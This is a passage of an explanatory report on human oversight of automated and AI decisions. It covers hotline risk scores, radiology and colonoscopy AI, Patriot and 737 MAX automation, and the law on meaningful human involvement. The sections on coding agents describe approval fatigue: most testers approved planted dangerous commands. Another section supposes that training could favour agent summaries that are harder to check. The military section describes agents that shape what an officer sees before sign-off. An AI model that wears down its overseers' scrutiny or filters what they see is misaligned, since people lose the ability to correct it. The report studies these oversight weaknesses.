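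Two layers of review may also add less than they seem to. If the board followed the rating, a judge who treats the board's proposal as further evidence counts the rating twice.

### A fault that tested the staff

An office can learn much more about its staff when the system goes wrong and someone later works out what it should have shown. This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. It labeled the highest-risk calls "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still decline to investigate one if a supervisor approved.

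A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. For example, database queries returned zeros for families that had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They studied 11,802 calls from before and after the program's introduction, excluding calls that the county was legally required to investigate.

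Workers investigated 66 per cent of the calls that carried the mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They handled the program's errors better when it had underestimated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others.

The investigations suggest these were good choices. Among the investigated calls with scores in this range, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The hotline workers had evidently noticed something that the displayed score left out.

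De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. Workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. Those records still showed the correct history when the program had read it as zero, and workers had time to inspect them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. It is uncertain whether people who start the job with the scores already on their screens would do as well.

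The fault was unusually easy to catch because it affected the score and not the family records that workers could look up. Looking up a record would not help if the record itself were misleading. The recalculated scores were also only the program's estimates of risk, so workers who departed from a wrong score did not always make the right decision. Workers still investigated more than half of the calls mistakenly labeled mandatory, and outside the highest range of scores, they did not clearly correct for scores that were too high.

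Workers in Allegheny County set aside about a third of all mandatory labels, although they needed a supervisor's approval each time. Polish counsellors only had to type a reason, yet they changed fewer than one rating in a hundred. This is probably because accepting a label in Allegheny created work, since the county then had to investigate a family and could investigate only so many, while accepting a rating in Poland finished the task. To predict how often staff will object, an office has to consider how much effort it takes to agree as well as to disagree.

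Here too, workers agreed with the program more often than it changed their decisions. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated 58 per cent before the program existed and 71 per cent afterwards. This suggests that the program changed about 13 decisions in every hundred such calls, although a comparison over time is weaker evidence than a trial.

### Disagreements about blood clots

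The most detailed record of daily use comes from an American hospital system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows radiologists looking for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Starting in August 2019, the hospitals introduced an AI that checks each scan for clots. When it detects one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows a bright orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Other scans get a grey marker and keep their place. The radiologist signs the diagnosis either way and is free to disagree with the AI.

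Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84 per cent of the scans that the AI flagged and found none in 97 per cent of those it did not flag. Overall, they agreed with it about 97 per cent of the time. But clots are uncommon, so most of that agreement would be expected by chance. The AI flagged about 11 per cent of scans, and radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10 per cent. Two readers who marked scans at random at those rates would agree on 81 per cent of them. The agreement rate is therefore no evidence that the AI altered many diagnoses. The share of scans with a diagnosed clot also barely changed after the AI was introduced, although changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

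Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the AI's flags in the first year, but only 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed clots and lawsuits.

The hospital's software also recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's image of the suspected clot before signing. The radiologists who did this least (for 8 per cent of flags on average) and those who did it most (for 45 per cent) both rejected about 19 per cent of flags, so an administrator who saw only the override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The researchers suggest that the first group mostly ignored the AI, while the second examined its evidence and found reasons to doubt it. Hovering is a rough sign of attention, since a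 radiologist can study the full scan without it.

It is hard to tell whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. The researchers looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days, but only 3.8 per cent of patients did. The table shows what happened to those whose first scan had produced a disagreement. The patient numbers are calculated from the published percentages and test results.

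| First scan | Patients scanned again | Second scan: both found no clot | Second scan: both found a clot | Second scan: only the radiologist found a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 48 | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Only the AI found a clot | 26 | 65% | 31% | 4% |

The second scans are weak evidence that the radiologists were right to reject most of the AI's flags and wrong about more than half of the clots that they alone had found. Patients with a diagnosed clot normally receive blood thinners, so the clot may be gone by the second scan, and patients without a clot may develop one between scans. Doctors also choose whom to scan again, probably because something still worries them, so these 74 patients are unlikely to resemble the others. The eight cases in which the radiologist rejected a flag, but the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan,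 deserve a closer look, though that scan alone cannot show that the radiologist missed a clot on the first.

The workload figures leave a similar gap. The average number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours and patients' death rates hardly changed. These results are reassuring about the service as a whole, but most of the 3.6 hours may be waiting time, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent looking at the images.

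### What a reviewer needs

The cases differ in four working conditions that probably affect whether people review a proposal or just pass it on.

| Case | Time | Information besides the AI's output | Power to change the result | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | About five minutes per interview | A short interview | Could change any rating | A typed reason, on record |
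| VioGén | Overloaded units | A meeting with the woman | Could only raise the risk level | An extra report |
| Allegheny hotline | Enough to look up records | The call and the family's full records | Needed a supervisor to set aside the highest-risk label | Asking the supervisor |
| Clot detection | Not measured directly | The full scan | Signed the diagnosis | Possible blame for a missed clot |

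Time matters because the other conditions depend on it. The Polish counsellor met every person she rated, which should have given her information that the program lacked, but she could not learn much in five minutes.

Workers need independent information for their overrides to be useful. The Allegheny workers could check the score against the records it came from. If the county had shown them only a summary of the program's inputs, the false zeros might have misled them too. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they also think that displaying the inputs might have helped someone discover the fault sooner.

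Authority has to include a way to correct the error, as another Home Office system shows. In November 2026, in a case separate from the IPIC complaint, the ICO reprimanded the department over Helios, which holds information for border checks. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), Helios users could not amend records themselves and had no dedicated way to report an error. In Helios's first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer make corrections. Even when officers could see that a record was wrong, the same traveller could still be stopped for additional checks on the next trip.

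The extra work of disagreeing is the easiest condition to change, but removing it altogether may be a mistake. Engineers can use written reasons to find where the program fails, and a claimant or a court can use them to see why an official departed from a recommendation. The problem is requiring reasons only when staff disagree. The benefits office could ask for a sentence of explanation either way, though staff may soon paste in the same sentence every time. It might be better to require reasons for a random sample of acceptances and rejections, and to have someone read them.

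None of these conditions guarantees careful work. The radiologists had the full scan and made the final decision, yet some rejected half of the AI's flags while others accepted nearly all.

### Why a low override rate proves so little

Suppose two benefits offices each review 1,000 suspensions proposed by a program and reject 20. In one office the program made 20 mistakes, and the caseworkers found them all. In the other it made 200, and the caseworkers found 20. Both offices report an override rate of 2 per cent, but the second wrongly suspends 180 people's benefits.

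A low override rate could mean that the program is accurate, that staff are too busy to check it, or that they disagree but are put off by the form they must fill in. It could also mean that they have already changed the inputs, as some Polish counsellors did. A high rate is not reliable evidence of care either, since people can also reject proposals without thinking.

To tell the two offices apart, someone has to find out how many of the accepted proposals were wrong. A manager could pick 50 of them at random each month and give them to an experienced caseworker who cannot see the score or the original decision. She should find almost no mistakes in the careful office and about nine in the careless one, where 180 of the 980 accepted proposals were wrong. Nine mistakes would be enough to alert the manager, provided the caseworker has time to telephone the employers.

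The office could also put wrong scores on copies of closed cases to see whether staff notice, as a deliberate version of Allegheny's accident. No claimant would lose money, but the test would work only if the copies looked like ordinary files and the errors resembled the program's real ones, such as treating late wages as hidden income.

Checking time records is easier, but it can only reveal bad reviews. If a caseworker accepted a suspension eight seconds after opening a file with a three-page letter in it, she did not read the letter. If she took ten minutes, she may have read it or been on the phone.

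## Supervising systems that act unless stopped

An approval system presents each suspension to a caseworker before it takes effect, so she at least opens the file, even if she accepts eight seconds later. If the program instead suspends payments unless she objects, she may never learn that the file exists. She has to find the decisions that need attention while the program keeps running.

To prevent a mistake, a supervisor must notice that something may be wrong, understand the problem, decide to intervene and act before the decision takes effect. Someone who approves decisions needs the same abilities, but a supervisor has only a fixed amount of time to use them.

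Suppose the program lists the warehouse worker's suspension on Monday morning and stops his payment at midnight on Thursday, which gives the caseworker 28 working hours. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The file waits in a long list until she opens it | 16 |
| Understand | She reads the employer's letter, telephones and waits for a call back | 9 |
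| Decide | She concludes that the wages came late and writes a note | 1 |
| Act | The payment system processes her instruction | 4 |
| **Total** | | **30** |

She reaches the right answer two hours too late. Reading faster would hardly help, because more than half of the time passes before she opens the file. The office would do better to put files with unread letters at the top of the list, or to give her a button that delays a suspension until the employer calls back.

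Even a supervisor with enough time can fail at any step. Suppose, again for illustration, that she notices 80 per cent of the mistaken suspensions and understands 80 per cent of those. She makes the right decision in 90 per cent of the cases she understands, and carries it out in time in 90 per cent of those. Although she succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time at each step, she stops only about 52 per cent of the mistaken suspensions.

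### Missiles and airliners

The American Patriot air-defence system detects aircraft and missiles, classifies them and guides interceptors towards them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriot batteries shot down a British fighter and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Another battery wrongly tracked a second American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

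The Patriot computer classified the British aircraft, a Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew thought they were about to be hit. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators blamed the misidentification on a failure in the device that should have marked the Tornado as friendly. They found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent.

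A British inquiry examined the procedures more closely. According to the UK government's summary of its findings, the crew had about one minute to decide, and Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also found the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles too loose for the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

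But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile were real, and the crew had little other information. According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon advisory panel found that Patriot units could not combine their own radar data with data from other battlefield sensors. The panel also concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. In the Tornado case, the crew already made the decision to fire, so a greater role would have helped only if it came with better information or more time.

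Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS did this without the pilots' approval. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. They had noticed the problem, but had little chance of understanding it because Boeing had not described MCAS in their manual.

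In March 2019, a false sensor reading on an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX set off MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down. The pilots cut power to the motor that moves the horizontal tail, which was the correct procedure. By then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This crash and that of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, which also involved MCAS, killed 346 people.

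The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement. Boeing's simulator tests of such movements had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, such as a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing therefore had not tested how pilots would handle several problems at once, as the real crews had to.

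A single accident can prove that a failure is possible, and a good investigation can often find the step at which supervision broke down. Accidents cannot show how often supervision fails, because successful interventions rarely lead to an inquiry. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely. If the aircraft had not crashed the next day, few people outside the airline would have heard of the fault. An accident also cannot show that less automation would have saved more lives. Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, and slower crews might have missed some of them.

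### Skill when the system is off

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation erodes the skills people need to take over from it, but for a long time there was little direct evidence of this from medical AI.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

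Late in 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Whether it was on depended on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with unassisted ones from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

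Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

This is a worrying result, but the AI may not have caused it. Patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not after the change, but they were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after it. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection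 rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work alone could have left doctors tired or hurried enough to miss more growths.

The results with the AI switched on make the study harder to interpret. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any AI, though that difference could be chance. If the AI had only weakened the doctors' unassisted work, their detection rate with its help should have been at least as high as before. Perhaps they searched less carefully even with the AI on, or perhaps the heavier workload reduced detection both with and without it.

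Budzyń and colleagues think regular exposure to AI probably makes doctors less focused when it is off. If so, trials that compare doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors without it perform worse than they used to. But the clinical harm is uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and doctors found six cancers before the AI arrived and eight afterwards. The study was too small to detect modest changes in such rare findings.

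Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a related possibility, "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each frame, and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is dangerous only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

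A lost habit should return faster than a lost skill, and a Norwegian trial provides some evidence on this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

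| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed measurably worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement largely disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because the doctors with the lowest rates did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI.

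The Norwegian trial is a weak test for experienced doctors, though. The AI did not help them find more growths, so they may never have relied on it much. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a drop of about five percentage points in their detection rate. The Polish arrangement is closer to how most supervisors work, because a supervisor who takes over in the middle of a shift has not had months to readjust.

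Sánchez's review found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, by contrast, unassisted detection held up over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues caution, however, that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway. The present evidence gives hospitals good reason to measure their doctors' unassisted performance regularly, though little reason to assume that it has already collapsed.

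### Approval fatigue

AI coding agents let users choose between approving each action and supervising the agent as it works. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. For a long time it asked for permission before each of these actions by default, but users could turn the requests off and watch it work instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

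Most requests probably concerned harmless commands, so a test with planted dangerous commands better shows how closely people were reading. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. They rejected about 17 per cent of the commands planted early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those planted after 50 or more requests.

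This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue may not explain all of it, because people who click quickly are also more likely to reach their fiftieth request. The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, the low rejection rate early in the sessions suggests that many people weren't reading the requests even before they had time to tire.

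Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the harm goes beyond fatigue. A person overseeing an agent has to follow its plan, its tools and its earlier actions, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. The person copes by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept the person's skills in practice. After some months, the person understands less of what the agent does and is less able to step in.

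Supervising systems that act unless stopped may also create a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users readily approve confident, simple summaries, training will favour such summaries, and the next version will be harder to check.

Each step in this argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for the argument as a whole. Much of the evidence comes from developers' accounts and from studies of people who use AI for other tasks, such as writing essays. These studies suggest that handing work to AI may weaken people's skills, but not that supervising AI does. Someone who spends an hour examining an agent's code might learn more than someone who writes the same code alone. To test the claim, researchers would have to track people who oversee agents and compare how many planted errors they catch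 at the start and after several months.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to judge, while an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first argument is stronger, because people could still learn something from using agents that change quickly.

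The paper proposes breaks, rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, and planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. These remedies work even when overseers have stopped noticing their own fatigue. But records of how quickly and how often someone approves are also workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and a manager could use them to judge staff instead of protecting their attention.

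### Watching instead of approving

The opposing view is that people can supervise better by approving less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, but by their 750th session people did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

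Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise as they gain experience, from checking each step before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action. The plan figures give this some support, since people who routinely approve single commands are evidently willing to object when they see a whole plan.

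The increase in interruptions is weaker support. People who approve each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. Some of the extra interruptions may replace those refusals. Not every interruption catches a mistake, either. Anthropic found that 32 per cent supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder was more sceptical, concluding from the same data that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

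Time also limits how much watching can achieve. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is long enough to stop an agent heading in the wrong direction, but a command that deletes a database may take less than a second. By January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people can watch a screen closely for that long.

Approval therefore makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent took 1,000 actions with that mix, a person would need to approve 8 and could review the rest afterwards. They would be more likely to read each request than if all 1,000 needed approval. However, Claude classified the actions from limited information, so the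 true share could be higher, and a series of reversible actions can still add up to serious harm.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that agents should save their requests for decisions that need human judgment, and should let people review related actions together. They disagree mainly about whether experienced users still understand enough to intervene well, and counts of interruptions do not measure that understanding.

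### Choosing military targets

People using Israel's Lavender system reportedly had to approve each decision but had almost no time to judge it. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. The officers said Lavender used AI to mark men as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

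The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and what they looked at would do much to settle the dispute.

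More time to review a proposed target would not necessarily solve the problem. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents can displace human judgment well before anyone sees the target. The paper concerns data fusion, the combining of drone video, intercepted messages, patrol reports and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Older software combined these sources using rules that people set in advance. An agent built on a language model can take a plain-language order, such as finding which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, and choose how to carry it out.

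An agent that recommends targets to an officer decides which sensors to point where, which reports to trust and when it has enough evidence to involve a person. It may also remember that shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour last time, and so accept weaker evidence. The officer then sees a clear picture and a recommended target. The officer formally decides whether to strike, but the agent has already made most of the judgments that explain why one truck is the target and another is not.

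Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but what the police chose to pass on explains the mistake. A caseworker in the benefits office who receives only files that score above 70 is in a similar position, except that she can still open those files and call the employer.

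One difficulty for this argument is that commanders have always relied on other people to select and interpret intelligence, and nobody concludes that their judgment is therefore empty. Davidovic's best reply is that a human analyst can usually be asked for reasons and held to account. An agent's choices depend on changing memories and an opaque model, so it may make different recommendations in two situations that look the same to an officer, and the officer may be unable to tell whether the difference reflects extra information or a mistake.

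It is also uncertain how far armies have gone in this direction. Davidovic uses Lattice, a battle-management system made by the defence company Anduril, to illustrate what such agents could do, but says there is no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its centre. But the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

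Davidovic thinks that having someone watch the agent in real time would not restore much control, because no one could follow so many choices without another AI system to interpret them. Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and calls for more testing, limits that no language model can reinterpret, and less reliance on a final human sign-off, which can become "window dressing". Access to the original footage and reports would also help officers in some cases, as the family records helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County, but officers would need far longer than 20 seconds to use this material.

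## What the law counts as a human decision

If the warehouse worker challenges the suspension of his rent money, his rights may depend on whether the caseworker or the program made the decision. Many laws give people extra protection against important decisions that a computer makes alone. An organisation may avoid those rules if it can point to a human decision-maker, so lawmakers and courts have had to work out how much that person must contribute to the decision.

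*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts, and found three approaches. Twenty texts, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that a computer makes with no human involvement. Most of these texts also let people ask for a human to reconsider such a decision.

Fourteen texts emphasise a person's discretion to depart from the algorithm. Ten concern American risk scores for criminal defendants or for reports of child abuse. Allegheny County, for example, defended its hotline score partly by stressing that supervisors had full discretion over which calls to investigate.

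The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh its output against all other relevant information.

A court can approve the use of an algorithm because a person keeps discretion over the decision, yet leave it unclear what the algorithm is for. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, since a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

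That criticism applies more to the court's reason for upholding the sentence than to its general rule, because a score can affect a sentence without determining it. But a judge's assurance that the score made no difference is hard to check. The Dane County researchers could estimate a score's influence only by hiding it in hundreds of cases.

### Credit scores and the GDPR

The best-known restriction on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Although the article describes a right, it works as a ban that applies even if nobody objects.

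The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Under the GDPR's preamble, a law may authorise automated decisions for fraud monitoring, so a country could in principle permit midnight suspensions if it provided these safeguards.

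In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a case in which one organisation calculated a score and another formally made the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

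The CJEU held that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused almost every loan application when the score was too low, which the CJEU treated as giving the score a determining role.

Under a narrower reading, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic because it had made no decision, and the bank did not know that logic. Under the Court's reading, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions and must give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

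The judgment comes close to setting a test of how much influence an aid has. But part of the evidence was how often banks' decisions agreed with the score, and banks might have turned down some of those applicants without it. The German court had found that the score normally determined the outcome, and the CJEU accepted that finding. In a disputed case, a court might need to know what the bank does when the score and its other evidence disagree.

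If an outside company calculated the fraud scores and the benefits office suspended nearly every payment with a score above 85, the company's score might count as the decision, whatever the caseworker clicked. The answer is less clear if the office calculated the scores itself. The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning, but its argument about a gap in protection concerned three separate parties, and an office that runs its own program can't blame an outside company for its own inability to explain the result.

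### When human intervention is meaningful

The SCHUFA judgment does not settle how carefully a caseworker must review a proposal. European regulators' guidelines state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", but rubber-stamping is hard to define. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), attempts a fuller account.

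Reviewers should be able to consider facts that the algorithm doesn't use, and sometimes to contact the person concerned. An algorithm might treat a misplaced comma as a suspiciously large payment, or an empty address field as evasion when the person has a protected address. Reviewers also need to understand roughly how the algorithm produces its results. If one person can't master both the subject and the software, the regulator suggests using a team.

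According to the document, a red risk score can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and a yes-or-no choice may rule out a solution that an official could have found before the algorithm was introduced. The regulator sets no minimum review time, because cases differ, but warns that daily targets can make intervention less meaningful. Reviewers must also be able in practice to reject a result. In one example, a manager sees that a performance warning concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system.

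The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing some randomly chosen people into the cases the algorithm selects, to keep reviewers alert. This would stop the caseworker from assuming that every file is suspicious, and it could reveal fraud that the program misses. But it would also put people under investigation for no reason except chance. The regulator itself warns that a request for more information can be a burden.

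These questions are meant for designing a process rather than scoring it, and the document leaves room for context. An office with good training but impossible targets could answer half of the questions well and still rubber-stamp its decisions. The regulator published the final guidance in July 2025. It does not settle when the outcome of a process is a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

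The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). A caseworker who studied every file but made the results slightly worse would not meet this definition, though she might do well on the Dutch questions because of her effort, time and independence. An office therefore needs evidence about outcomes to show that it meets the EDPS's definition, whereas it can answer the Dutch questions mostly by examining its working conditions.

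### The British and Californian tests

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A fraud score is profiling, so a decision based mostly on one is more likely to count as solely automated. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify what counts.

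The Act also permits most solely automated decisions, as long as people are told about them and can respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits. Failing the test therefore matters less in Britain than in the EU, where a solely automated decision is unlawful unless an exception applies.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those about loans, housing and jobs, have until 1 January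 2027 to comply. The regulations do not bind public agencies, so they would cover a commercial landlord who uses such technology to screen tenants, but not a city benefits office.

California's test concerns what the reviewer does, whereas the SCHUFA judgment depended on how strongly the lender draws on the score. Suppose a bank clerk studies every application carefully but refuses almost everyone with a low score. Under California's definition, the clerk is involved in the decision. In the EU, the credit agency's score might still be an automated decision if the clerk draws strongly on it.

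### Designing systems that people can oversee

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight without asking whether a decision is human. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which sets out the amended text, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

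- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The list covers people who approve decisions and people who supervise a running system. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

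The article is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since Qazi's physicians followed flawed advice even after a 20-hour course on AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that supply AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also questions whether anyone can enforce a duty to make people aware. A supplier can provide a clear warning and a working reject button, but it has limited power over an office that assigns an overseer forty proposals a day. Other parts of the Act do place duties on the organisations that use high-risk systems, including choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

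As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new dates depend on the system:

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Used for a purpose listed in the Act, such as deciding on essential public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
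| Part of a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | When its design changes significantly |
| Already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

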